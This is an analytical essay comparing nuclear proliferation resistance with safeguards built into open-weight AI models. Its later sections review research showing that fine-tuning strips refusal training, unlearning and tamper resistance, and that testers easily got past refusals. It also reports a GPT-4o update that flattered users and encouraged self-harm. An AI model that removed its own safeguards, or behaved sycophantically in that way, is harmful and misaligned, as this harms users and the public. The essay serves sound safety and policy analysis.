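INFCE had compared technical measures with safeguards and institutions. At a meeting in Como in 2002, the IAEA combined them in a single definition of proliferation resistance. *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, by Scherer, Bojja and colleagues, reproduces it as the characteristic of a nuclear energy system that "impedes the diversion or undeclared production of ...", or the misuse of technology, by states seeking nuclear explosives. A system's resistance depends on its technical design, how its owner operates it, institutional arrangements and safeguards. The definition excludes theft by terrorists, which comes under physical protection.

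Under this definition a reactor's resistance is not fixed, because the same model would be more resistant in a country that accepts strict inspections than in one that does not. Analysts divide the factors that affect resistance into intrinsic features, which come from the technical design, and extrinsic measures, which come from what states decide and promise. An opaque coolant that hides the fuel is an intrinsic feature, while a treaty that lets inspectors into the building is an extrinsic measure.

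The Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022) describes an intrinsic feature as "likely very difficult or impossible to alter". Several measures on INFCE's list, such as spiking, would not fit that description.

The forum, in which governments cooperate on new reactor types, has a method for assessing designs. Analysts first choose a challenge, such as secret diversion, misuse of a plant, or a state openly breaking its promises. They then divide the system into materials, plants and transport links, trace the routes a state could take through them, and ask what would slow or reveal each attempt. They describe the outcome with six measures: technical difficulty, cost, time, the type of weapons material, the probability of detection, and how efficiently inspectors could use their resources.

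Pilat's *Proliferation Resistance for Fast Reactors and Related Fuel Cycles* reports how experts applied this method to a fast reactor, a type that includes breeders. In one scenario, the owner secretly puts uranium targets around the core to make plutonium. The experts thought this would be neither expensive nor difficult for a state, so resistance to it depended almost entirely on whether inspectors could track material entering and leaving the reactor. Fewer openings for moving fuel would make that tracking easier.

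INPRO, an IAEA project on new reactors and fuel cycles, uses a checklist instead. It has five requirements:

- The state's non-proliferation commitments and policies are adequate.
- Its nuclear material and technology are unattractive for weapons.
- Inspectors can readily apply safeguards.
- The system combines several design features and outside measures.
- The combination is efficient for the operator and acceptable to the state.

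Each INPRO requirement has criteria, and an unmet criterion indicates a gap that designers or governments should close. INPRO gives no overall score or ranking. Its basic principle is that design features and outside measures are both essential, which is close to INFCE's conclusion. It also shares INFCE's main limitation, since it considers only declared systems and leaves out secret plants, illicit purchases and intent.

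### Whether scores help governments decide

At a National Academies workshop in 2011, William Charlton of Texas A&M University explained what most methods omit. Proliferation risk can be written as a sum over every route n that a state might take:

Risk = Σ Lₙ × Pₙ × Cₙ

L is the likelihood per unit of time that the state tries the route, P is the probability that it succeeds without timely detection, and C is the consequence. Most methods estimate only P, because L and C are hard to estimate. INFCE had similarly excluded governments' motives. A design that halves P along one route may hardly reduce the total if the state can switch to another route, and the history of centrifuges suggests that states do switch.

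Charlton thought that none of the methods could easily answer policy makers' questions. Dunbar Lockwood of NNSA questioned whether measuring small differences would help decisions or confuse them. His office had found no differences between advanced reprocessing methods large enough to change American policy on where to put plants or how strictly to guard them. He added that people too often took "proliferation resistant" to mean "proliferation-proof". Stratford, who negotiated nuclear agreements, thought the decisive questions were political.

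Robert Bari of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who worked on the Generation IV method, made a more modest case for it. He said that analysts could use it to compare designs and learned from working through the routes, even if they could not reduce the result to one number. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the method more useful to engineers than to a government deciding whether to let another country buy a plant. The speakers were giving their own views, and the workshop did not seek a consensus.

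### Acton's objection

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a broader objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Acton (2009) argued in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* that many supposedly resistant technologies help only if states choose to use them as intended, and that nothing obliges states to do so. He did not object to technology that hinders diversion or makes it easier to detect.

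One of his examples was a South Korean and Canadian plan to run CANDU reactors on spent fuel from light-water reactors. A plant would grind up the fuel without dissolving it, and the plutonium that came out of the CANDU would be less attractive for weapons. But a country that bought a CANDU for this purpose could lawfully run it on natural uranium instead, perhaps claiming that the special fuel was too expensive. If the plan made CANDUs more popular, it might create more opportunities for proliferation.

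Acton made a similar point about breeders. Designers proposed reprocessing the high-quality plutonium bred around the core together with the lower-quality plutonium inside it, but a state could reprocess them separately. Adding substances to fresh fuel to make its plutonium less suitable for weapons would work only if every supplier sold only treated fuel and the reactor's owner made no fuel of its own. He did not expect governments to accept such limits.

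He also rejected the claim that reprocessing would discourage new enrichment plants by reducing demand for enriched uranium, and the five cases support his view. The small programmes that worried other governments, such as Pakistan's and Iraq's, were not meant to make money, so a smaller market would not have deterred them.

Pilat, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and was writing at about the same time, argued for continued work on design, though not in direct reply to Acton. He accepted that no technology could stop a determined state and that measures other than design mattered most. But he thought design could still make proliferation harder, slower and more expensive, and might help even more against terrorists. He was most hopeful about plants that inspectors could monitor easily. He was sceptical of radiation barriers, which interfere with safeguards, as the U.S. Department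 of Energy had found in 1980.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Acton's objection is very strong against features that the owner can drop by ordering different fuel or changing a procedure. It is weaker against features that would take months of visible rebuilding to undo, such as a core with no room for extra uranium. Pilat wanted designers to pursue such features but was not sure that they could be achieved or checked. Acton's objection also hardly applies to research reactor conversion, because an owner who wants to go back needs someone to supply highly enriched fuel. His warning that resistant technology could make matters worse is plausible but remains a prediction, since nobody has commercialised the CANDU scheme.

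### Claims for advanced reactors

Companies now make similar claims for a new generation of reactors. X-energy, an American company, told a National Academies committee that its Xe-100 was "extremely proliferation-resistant". The reactor's fuel consists of about 220,000 graphite balls, called pebbles, each containing 7 grams of uranium in tough coated particles. According to the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a state would need about 69,000 fresh pebbles for one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, or about 61,500 spent pebbles for one significant quantity of plutonium. It could hardly remove that many at once from an operating reactor without being detected.

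The committee was less impressed by the company's other arguments. X-energy called the plutonium in spent pebbles useless for weapons, but almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes has some weapons value. The company also said the particles were very hard to break open, but it was developing a way to recover uranium from rejected particles in its own factory. That process is for fresh fuel, but a state that could make the particles economically would probably learn to take them apart.

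Pebbles also make slow diversion harder to detect. They have no serial numbers, they move through the reactor continuously, and the instruments that count them have errors of 0.1 to 5 per cent. Other designs involve similar compromises. Some small reactors would run for 20 years without refuelling, which would make it harder for the owner to remove fuel but would also prevent inspectors from checking the core every year. In sodium-cooled reactors such as TerraPower's Natrium, inspectors cannot see the fuel because liquid sodium is opaque.

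Engineers have responded by giving more attention to inspection. At an IAEA meeting on fast reactors in Vienna on 18–21 August 2025, one of the four tracks covered how easily inspectors could apply safeguards. The programme (IAEA, 2025) lists a TerraPower talk on Natrium and a Canadian talk on using ultrasound to identify fuel inside a core. Scherer and colleagues called for combining design, operating rules and institutional safeguards, and suggested that the multinational fuel centres INFCE had hoped for 45 years earlier might be needed.

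### How safe is uranium just below 20 per cent?

Most of these reactors, including Natrium and the Xe-100, would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. It is legally low-enriched, and converted research reactors have used it for decades. In a June article in *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that it can be used directly in a bomb. Using a Manhattan Project formula for estimating a bomb's yield, they concluded that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon. Between several hundred kilograms and a tonne of 19.75 per cent uranium might match or exceed the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A tonne would form a ball 46 cm across, which is too heavy for most missiles but could be carried by a van or a boat.

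Kemp and colleagues wanted an official review by weapons experts and suggested limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12 per cent enrichment. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors worldwide had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It said their article ignored safeguards, and it objected to the United States changing an international limit on its own. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, argued that any limit should balance risks against benefits and that a lower one would have real drawbacks for reactor technology.

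The record of research reactors is reassuring, but a single research reactor holds too little HALEU for a practical bomb, as Kemp and colleagues point out, while some planned power reactors would hold several tonnes. According to the National Academies, it takes about 780 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent to sustain a chain reaction without a surrounding reflector. This bare critical mass is 16 times that of pure uranium-235. American weapons laboratories have called such material "impractical, but not impossible" to use in a weapon.

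Kemp and colleagues overstated how quickly a country with HALEU could build a bomb when they called it "only days away". The IAEA estimates seven to ten days even for plutonium that is already metal. Outsiders cannot settle whether a HALEU bomb is practical, because the best calculations are classified.

The risk from further enrichment is easier to establish. Making weapons-grade uranium from 19.75 per cent material takes about a third as much work as making it from ordinary reactor fuel. A secret plant could therefore be a third of the size, or finish in a third of the time. An IAEA expert told the National Academies committee that this might save a state about a month. He did not think that would seriously affect the agency's ability to detect a diversion in time. That may be right for one or two stolen containers at a known site, but wide use of HALEU would put the material in many more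 places.

All sides wanted the U.S. government to study the matter. In January 2025, Hruby wrote that NNSA was completing plans to commission a National Academies report, and noted that such assessments were largely classified (*NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). Later that year, Lyman still considered the risks of theft and proliferation inadequately studied (*Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*).

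### The American return to reprocessing

The United States has also moved back towards reprocessing. President Reagan lifted Carter's deferral in 1981, but companies did not resume commercial work. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14302, directing the Department of Energy to consider recycling spent fuel and to offer surplus plutonium to industry instead of diluting most of it for disposal. The American Nuclear Society wants the government to make parts of its uranium-235 and uranium-233 stocks available too. In January 2026 the department asked states whether they would host sites that could combine enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and waste disposal.

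The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the direct danger at home is theft. The National Academies committee found that fuel cycles that separate weapons-usable material carry greater risks of proliferation and terrorism than the once-through cycle. New methods such as pyroprocessing, which separates metals in molten salt, have not removed these risks. Stratford said in 2011 that early hopes of avoiding easy access to weapons material no longer seemed justified.

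Warren Miller, a former head of the Department of Energy's nuclear office, told the 2011 workshop that other governments might copy a technology the United States adopted, and that its makers would want to export it. The buyer's government would then control the exported plant.

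## Safeguards built into AI models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight AI model controls it as fully as a government controls a plant on its own soil. A language model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that determine the text it produces in response to input. The developer starts with random weights and adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text, which for a leading model contains trillions of tokens. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer then fine-tunes the model, adjusting the weights further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Fine-tuning costs little compared with pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it.

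A model-level safeguard is a protection against misuse built into a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can therefore only hope to make removing safeguards difficult, and some safeguards take much more work to remove than others.

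### Training a model to refuse

Developers commonly fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests, either by training it on examples of such refusals or by rewarding it when it refuses. This changes how the model responds but leaves what it learned in pretraining largely intact.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how easily someone could reverse their training to refuse unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, cut its refusal rate on such requests to nearly 0 per cent while preserving its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it would not answer. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above human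 experts.

Some open-weight models refuse very little to begin with. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing centre, thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that the model helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

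The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this with little effort.

Refusal training stops people who use a model unmodified and give up when it refuses. But once one person removes the refusals from an open-weight model and publishes the altered copy, anyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

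### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues also wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if it stopped refusing harmful requests. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model further with OpenAI's best methods, once for biology and once for hacking.

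The retrained model scored lower than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests, and on that one it scored one point higher. On four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below "High" in both biology and hacking.

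This was good evidence for releasing that model in 2025, but not for relying on refusal training, which had failed completely. The risk stayed low because the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous even without its refusals. That would not be true of a more capable model with the same training, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well. The researchers had not retrained those other models, so they may have overstated what gpt-oss added. But if developers judge each release against the last, a long series of models could each pass by adding only a little, while the total risk grew.

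As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents, and filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

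The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making a biological weapon. On the standard version of this test, always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version that did not show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

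O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

Ten thousand steps of retraining, however, took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such retraining costs perhaps tens of dollars.

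Suitable text may be harder to get than computing time. The text that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, including its tests. They thought an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. Their estimate is plausible, but nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. Casper and colleagues leave open whether data would be a bottleneck.

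Filtering failed more clearly when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model would add little. This is a good argument when the person needs one fact from an abstract, but a weaker one when a novice needs someone to find twenty papers, work out which ones matter and explain them. A model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information on it, but Casper and colleagues say nobody had directly tested this in large models.

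The amount of filtering matters too. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and found no substantial difference in biology. A model can evidently learn a subject well from half of a very large body of data. The two models may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than O'Brien and colleagues' controlled comparison, but it suggests that moderate filtering achieves little.

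Removing individual words and phrases from the training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and training models with up to 1.8 billion weights. With the finer filter, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to using about one thirtieth of the computing. The model with the finer filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology, but the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

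Rathi and Radford also answered the objection that a model must be trained on dangerous material to recognise and refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model with the finer filter refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. It apparently only had to detect that a subject was unfamiliar. The model whose training data was filtered by document did badly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

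Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge that comes from a limited set of texts, such as a branch of biology. It works much less well for general behaviour, such as producing abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A developer who removed everything useful for attacks might also make the model bad at securing software.

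### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires developers to decide what to exclude before an expensive training run. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. In a common method called RMU, the developer fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays mostly unchanged. Circuit breaking similarly diverts the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up.

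These methods perform well until someone alters the model. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. Models with circuit breaking also failed to answer questions even when the answer was in the prompt, so adding it to filtering gave a protection that filtering alone did not. But no combination worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the information.

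Unlearning is fragile because it mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Further training on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A company that adapted a protected model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

Rathi and Radford compared how hard it is to reverse RMU, an unlearning method, with how hard it is to reverse their filters. In their largest models, restoring normal medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after word-level filtering as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The gap widened as the models grew, which is a bad sign for unlearning because the models that worry governments are hundreds of times larger.

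O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite thousands of biology papers to include errors and added the results to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the false papers had made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Training that resists later alteration

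Some developers try to protect a model's safeguards by training it to resist tampering. During training, they simulate an attempt to alter the model, see what changes, and adjust the weights so that the same attempt would have less effect.

The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow range of alterations, and an attacker can choose one outside that range. Methods that last longer have tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

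Results have also been hard to compare, because research groups used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concluded that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make.

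The most promising recent result comes from adding resistance during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered medical documents out of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to train on to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

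| Safeguard | Tokens to undo it, model with 113 million weights | Tokens to undo it, model with about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Word-level filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, suppression made the model 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with every increase in size that Glarou and Jaggi tried. If the advantage kept growing, it could matter a great deal for large models. But their largest model was tiny by current standards, and they tested only medicine.

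The absolute numbers are much less encouraging. Two million tokens is about 1.6 million words, or roughly sixteen long books, and 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data. Every safeguard in the comparison failed within the amounts of retraining that Glarou and Jaggi tried. Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 therefore describes how slowly a model learns medicine from filtered text, not how much retraining it takes to put the knowledge back, since someone with the weights can use unfiltered text.

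Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering by training on about 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 3,000 times as many. The results probably differ mainly because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer factual questions. The filtered subjects and model sizes also differed, and Glarou and Jaggi looked for the settings that would retrain each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of tampering would probably have worked better than theirs, so fewer tokens might be enough to undo their filtering.

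None of these experiments used real weapons knowledge or a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models a key gap in the evidence. In the results so far, thorough filtering is the strongest of the established methods and refusal training is among the weakest. Even thorough filtering would probably delay a competent person with good data by only days or weeks, and most of that time would be spent collecting the data.

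### Controls that stay with the developer

The developer of a closed model can add further protections outside the weights, because customers send requests to its computers and get back only the answers. It can filter requests and responses, check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and ban offenders. It can also offer a risky model to a small group of users first. AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans all depend on control over access to the model. A developer can supply filters with an open-weight model, but users can switch them off.

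Rathi and Radford write that easily found tricks defeat even the filters on closed models, but O'Brien and colleagues expect such filters to block many attacks, though not all. The developer of a closed model can at least respond when a control fails, by improving the filter, closing the user's account or withdrawing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, then returned to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because it cannot recall the copies.

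Access controls can also make filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a closed model without dual-use biology, then let it consult a database on the subject only when a trusted researcher is using the model. The model's ability to use information from the prompt, a weakness in an open-weight model, would then be an advantage.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can keep control of them for a while first. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Such a delay gives a company time to see how people use the model and to correct problems. By mid-October outside analysts included GLM-5.3 in their rankings of open-weight models, and Z.ai could no longer correct any problems that remained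 when it published the weights.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to share a model without releasing it completely. A developer could keep some of the weights on its own computers, tie the model to particular chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Withholding weights slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encryption works only for models with tens of millions of weights, far too few for a leading language model. All three methods would also take away much of the freedom people want from open weights, to run and change a model without asking anyone.

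### How far open-weight models lag behind

Access controls on the best closed models matter most while no open-weight model can do the same things, a period that is now short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and a closed model had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

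This lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Both figures start from the public release of a closed model. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the time from when a capability first exists to when anyone can download it may be longer.

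The lag in cybersecurity appears to be somewhat greater. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a combined index of hacking ability. AISI had put the lag at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a company network. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

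These estimates are too rough to show that the gap widened between the summer and October. They also differ on whether open-weight models lag most in hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as a six-month-old closed model overall, but as good as a four-month-old one in cybersecurity.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. It warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match those jumps as quickly.

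Open-weight models may also be cheaper to use once they catch up. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Someone with suitable computers could run either Chinese model privately, without any developer seeing the requests.

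## Whether the nuclear finding applies to AI misuse

Most of INFCE's reasoning about technical measures for nuclear fuel would hold for other technologies. A barrier built into a technology is weak against someone who holds the technology and has the skill and time to alter it, such as a government with its own reprocessing plant. It is much stronger against someone who lacks even one of the three, as a thief usually does.

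Nobody seems to have applied this finding to AI, although people often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. The precedents it describes include the IAEA, the NPT, arms control treaties and the Baruch Plan (a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy), but not INFCE. The comparison in this section therefore rests on its own reasoning and not on established research.

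AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too much from nuclear technology for governments to base policy on the analogy. This is a good reason not to copy nuclear institutions. It matters less for the narrower claim about barriers, because anyone can check who can alter an AI model and how easily.

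### Four kinds of misuse

How well the nuclear finding fits depends on who runs the model and who wants to misuse it.

| Who runs the model | Who wants to misuse it | What the misuser controls | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer | A casual user | Only the requests | A thief without tools outside a guarded plant |
| Its developer | A well-resourced group or government | Requests from many accounts, and sometimes a retraining service | A skilled thief, or a customer of a foreign plant |
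| Anyone who downloads it | A casual user | The weights, but without the skill to alter them | A country with spent fuel and no reprocessing plant |
| Anyone who downloads it | A well-resourced group or government | The weights, with skill and time | A state that owns the plant |

A casual user of a hosted model is the easiest to stop, because the user has neither the weights nor much skill, and the developer can add filters and bans to the model's own refusals. But the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards varied greatly between companies, so a user whom one company's model refuses could look for another company's model that helps.

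A well-resourced group has a better chance against a hosted model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, although developers have made their models more robust. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives up part of the advantage of keeping the weights private. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older closed model, with ten examples for less than $0.20. The developer can still inspect customers' fine-tuning data and withdraw the service, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

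Such a group could also avoid hosted models. The security blog Educated Guesswork points out that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already powerful enough for many purposes. This is roughly like building a secret centrifuge plant instead of using a safeguarded reactor, except that downloading a model takes far less work.

The nuclear comparison is most misleading for a casual user of an open-weight model. Someone who cannot alter a model only has to find a copy that somebody else has altered, whereas a country with spent fuel and no reprocessing plant has to build one before it can use the plutonium. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Presumably few of the people who use them could have made the modifications.

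A well-resourced group with an open-weight model is in much the same position as a government with its own plant, so INFCE's finding applies almost unchanged. The barrier may matter even less to a large government, which could train its own model. Across the four cases, releasing the weights matters more than the misuser's resources, because it lets even unskilled people use what skilled people have done.

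### Where AI is easier to protect

Concern about AI misuse is mostly about individuals, criminals and small terrorist groups. INFCE found technical measures powerful against theft by such groups. That finding applies well to safeguards on hosted models but only partly to safeguards on open-weight ones. A nuclear thief has to work in hiding while others search for the material, whereas someone who downloads a model can work on it at home for months. A small group with an open-weight model can therefore have the privacy and time that a government has, though it still lacks a government's staff.

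Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data resembles converting research reactors away from highly enriched fuel, which was INFCE's most successful technical measure. Both remove the dangerous material instead of restricting its use, so reversing either requires a new supply of highly enriched fuel or suitable text. Text is much easier to find and copy than uranium. But if good data turns out to be the main obstacle to restoring the missing knowledge, limiting access to the most dangerous datasets would make filtering more effective, as limits on highly enriched fuel did for reactor conversion.

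The developer of a hosted model also keeps the model and supplies only its output, much as a country might export electricity instead of a power station. The developer can therefore change the model without asking its customers, whereas an exporter could not redesign a reprocessing plant after selling it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to turn fixed safeguards into continuing ones while the developer controls the model.

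Finally, an attacker needs more than an AI model's answer to make a weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that in past nuclear cases, information about weapon design was often not enough for proliferation. Biological attackers would likewise need materials, equipment and practical skill. These needs give governments other places to intervene, though they do not make the safeguards built into a model any harder to remove.

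### Where AI is harder to protect

Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied at almost no cost, and the original owner still has them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights. The nearest parallel is probably A. Q. Khan's sale of centrifuge designs, but his customers still had to build and run the machines, while someone who receives an altered model needs only a suitable computer.

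Copying changes what it means for a barrier to be strong. Suppose that a protection defeats 999 of every 1,000 people who try to remove it, and that 5,000 people try independently. If each had to succeed alone, about five would get through. But the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent

and that person can give the altered model to the other 4,999. People share tricks for getting past hosted models too, but the developer can block a trick once it becomes known. For an open-weight model, it is therefore more useful to ask how much work the most capable person willing to share would need to do than how many people the protection would stop.

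Alteration also leaves little for an inspector to find. IAEA inspectors can check a seal, weigh a container or wipe a surface for dust. Nobody has a right to inspect the computer of someone who has downloaded a model, and an inspector might not recognise an altered copy. Casper and colleagues explain that developers can add identifying marks, called watermarks, to a model or its output. Current output watermarks can become undetectable after common changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or compression. Researchers can sometimes work out which model another came from by comparing their weights, but checking all of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, would take millions of comparisons.

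AI also lacks a scarce material that can be counted. The closest counterpart to uranium is the advanced computer chip, which is hard to make and comes from few suppliers. Chips limit who can train a leading model, but altering such a model takes far fewer chips, as the retraining experiments showed.

The number of chips needed for a given ability also keeps falling, whereas the material needed for a nuclear bomb has not shrunk in the same way. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggests imagining that the uranium needed for a small bomb shrank every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, she says, because soil contains traces of uranium. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October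 2024, which supports the comparison.

### Is safety a property of the model?

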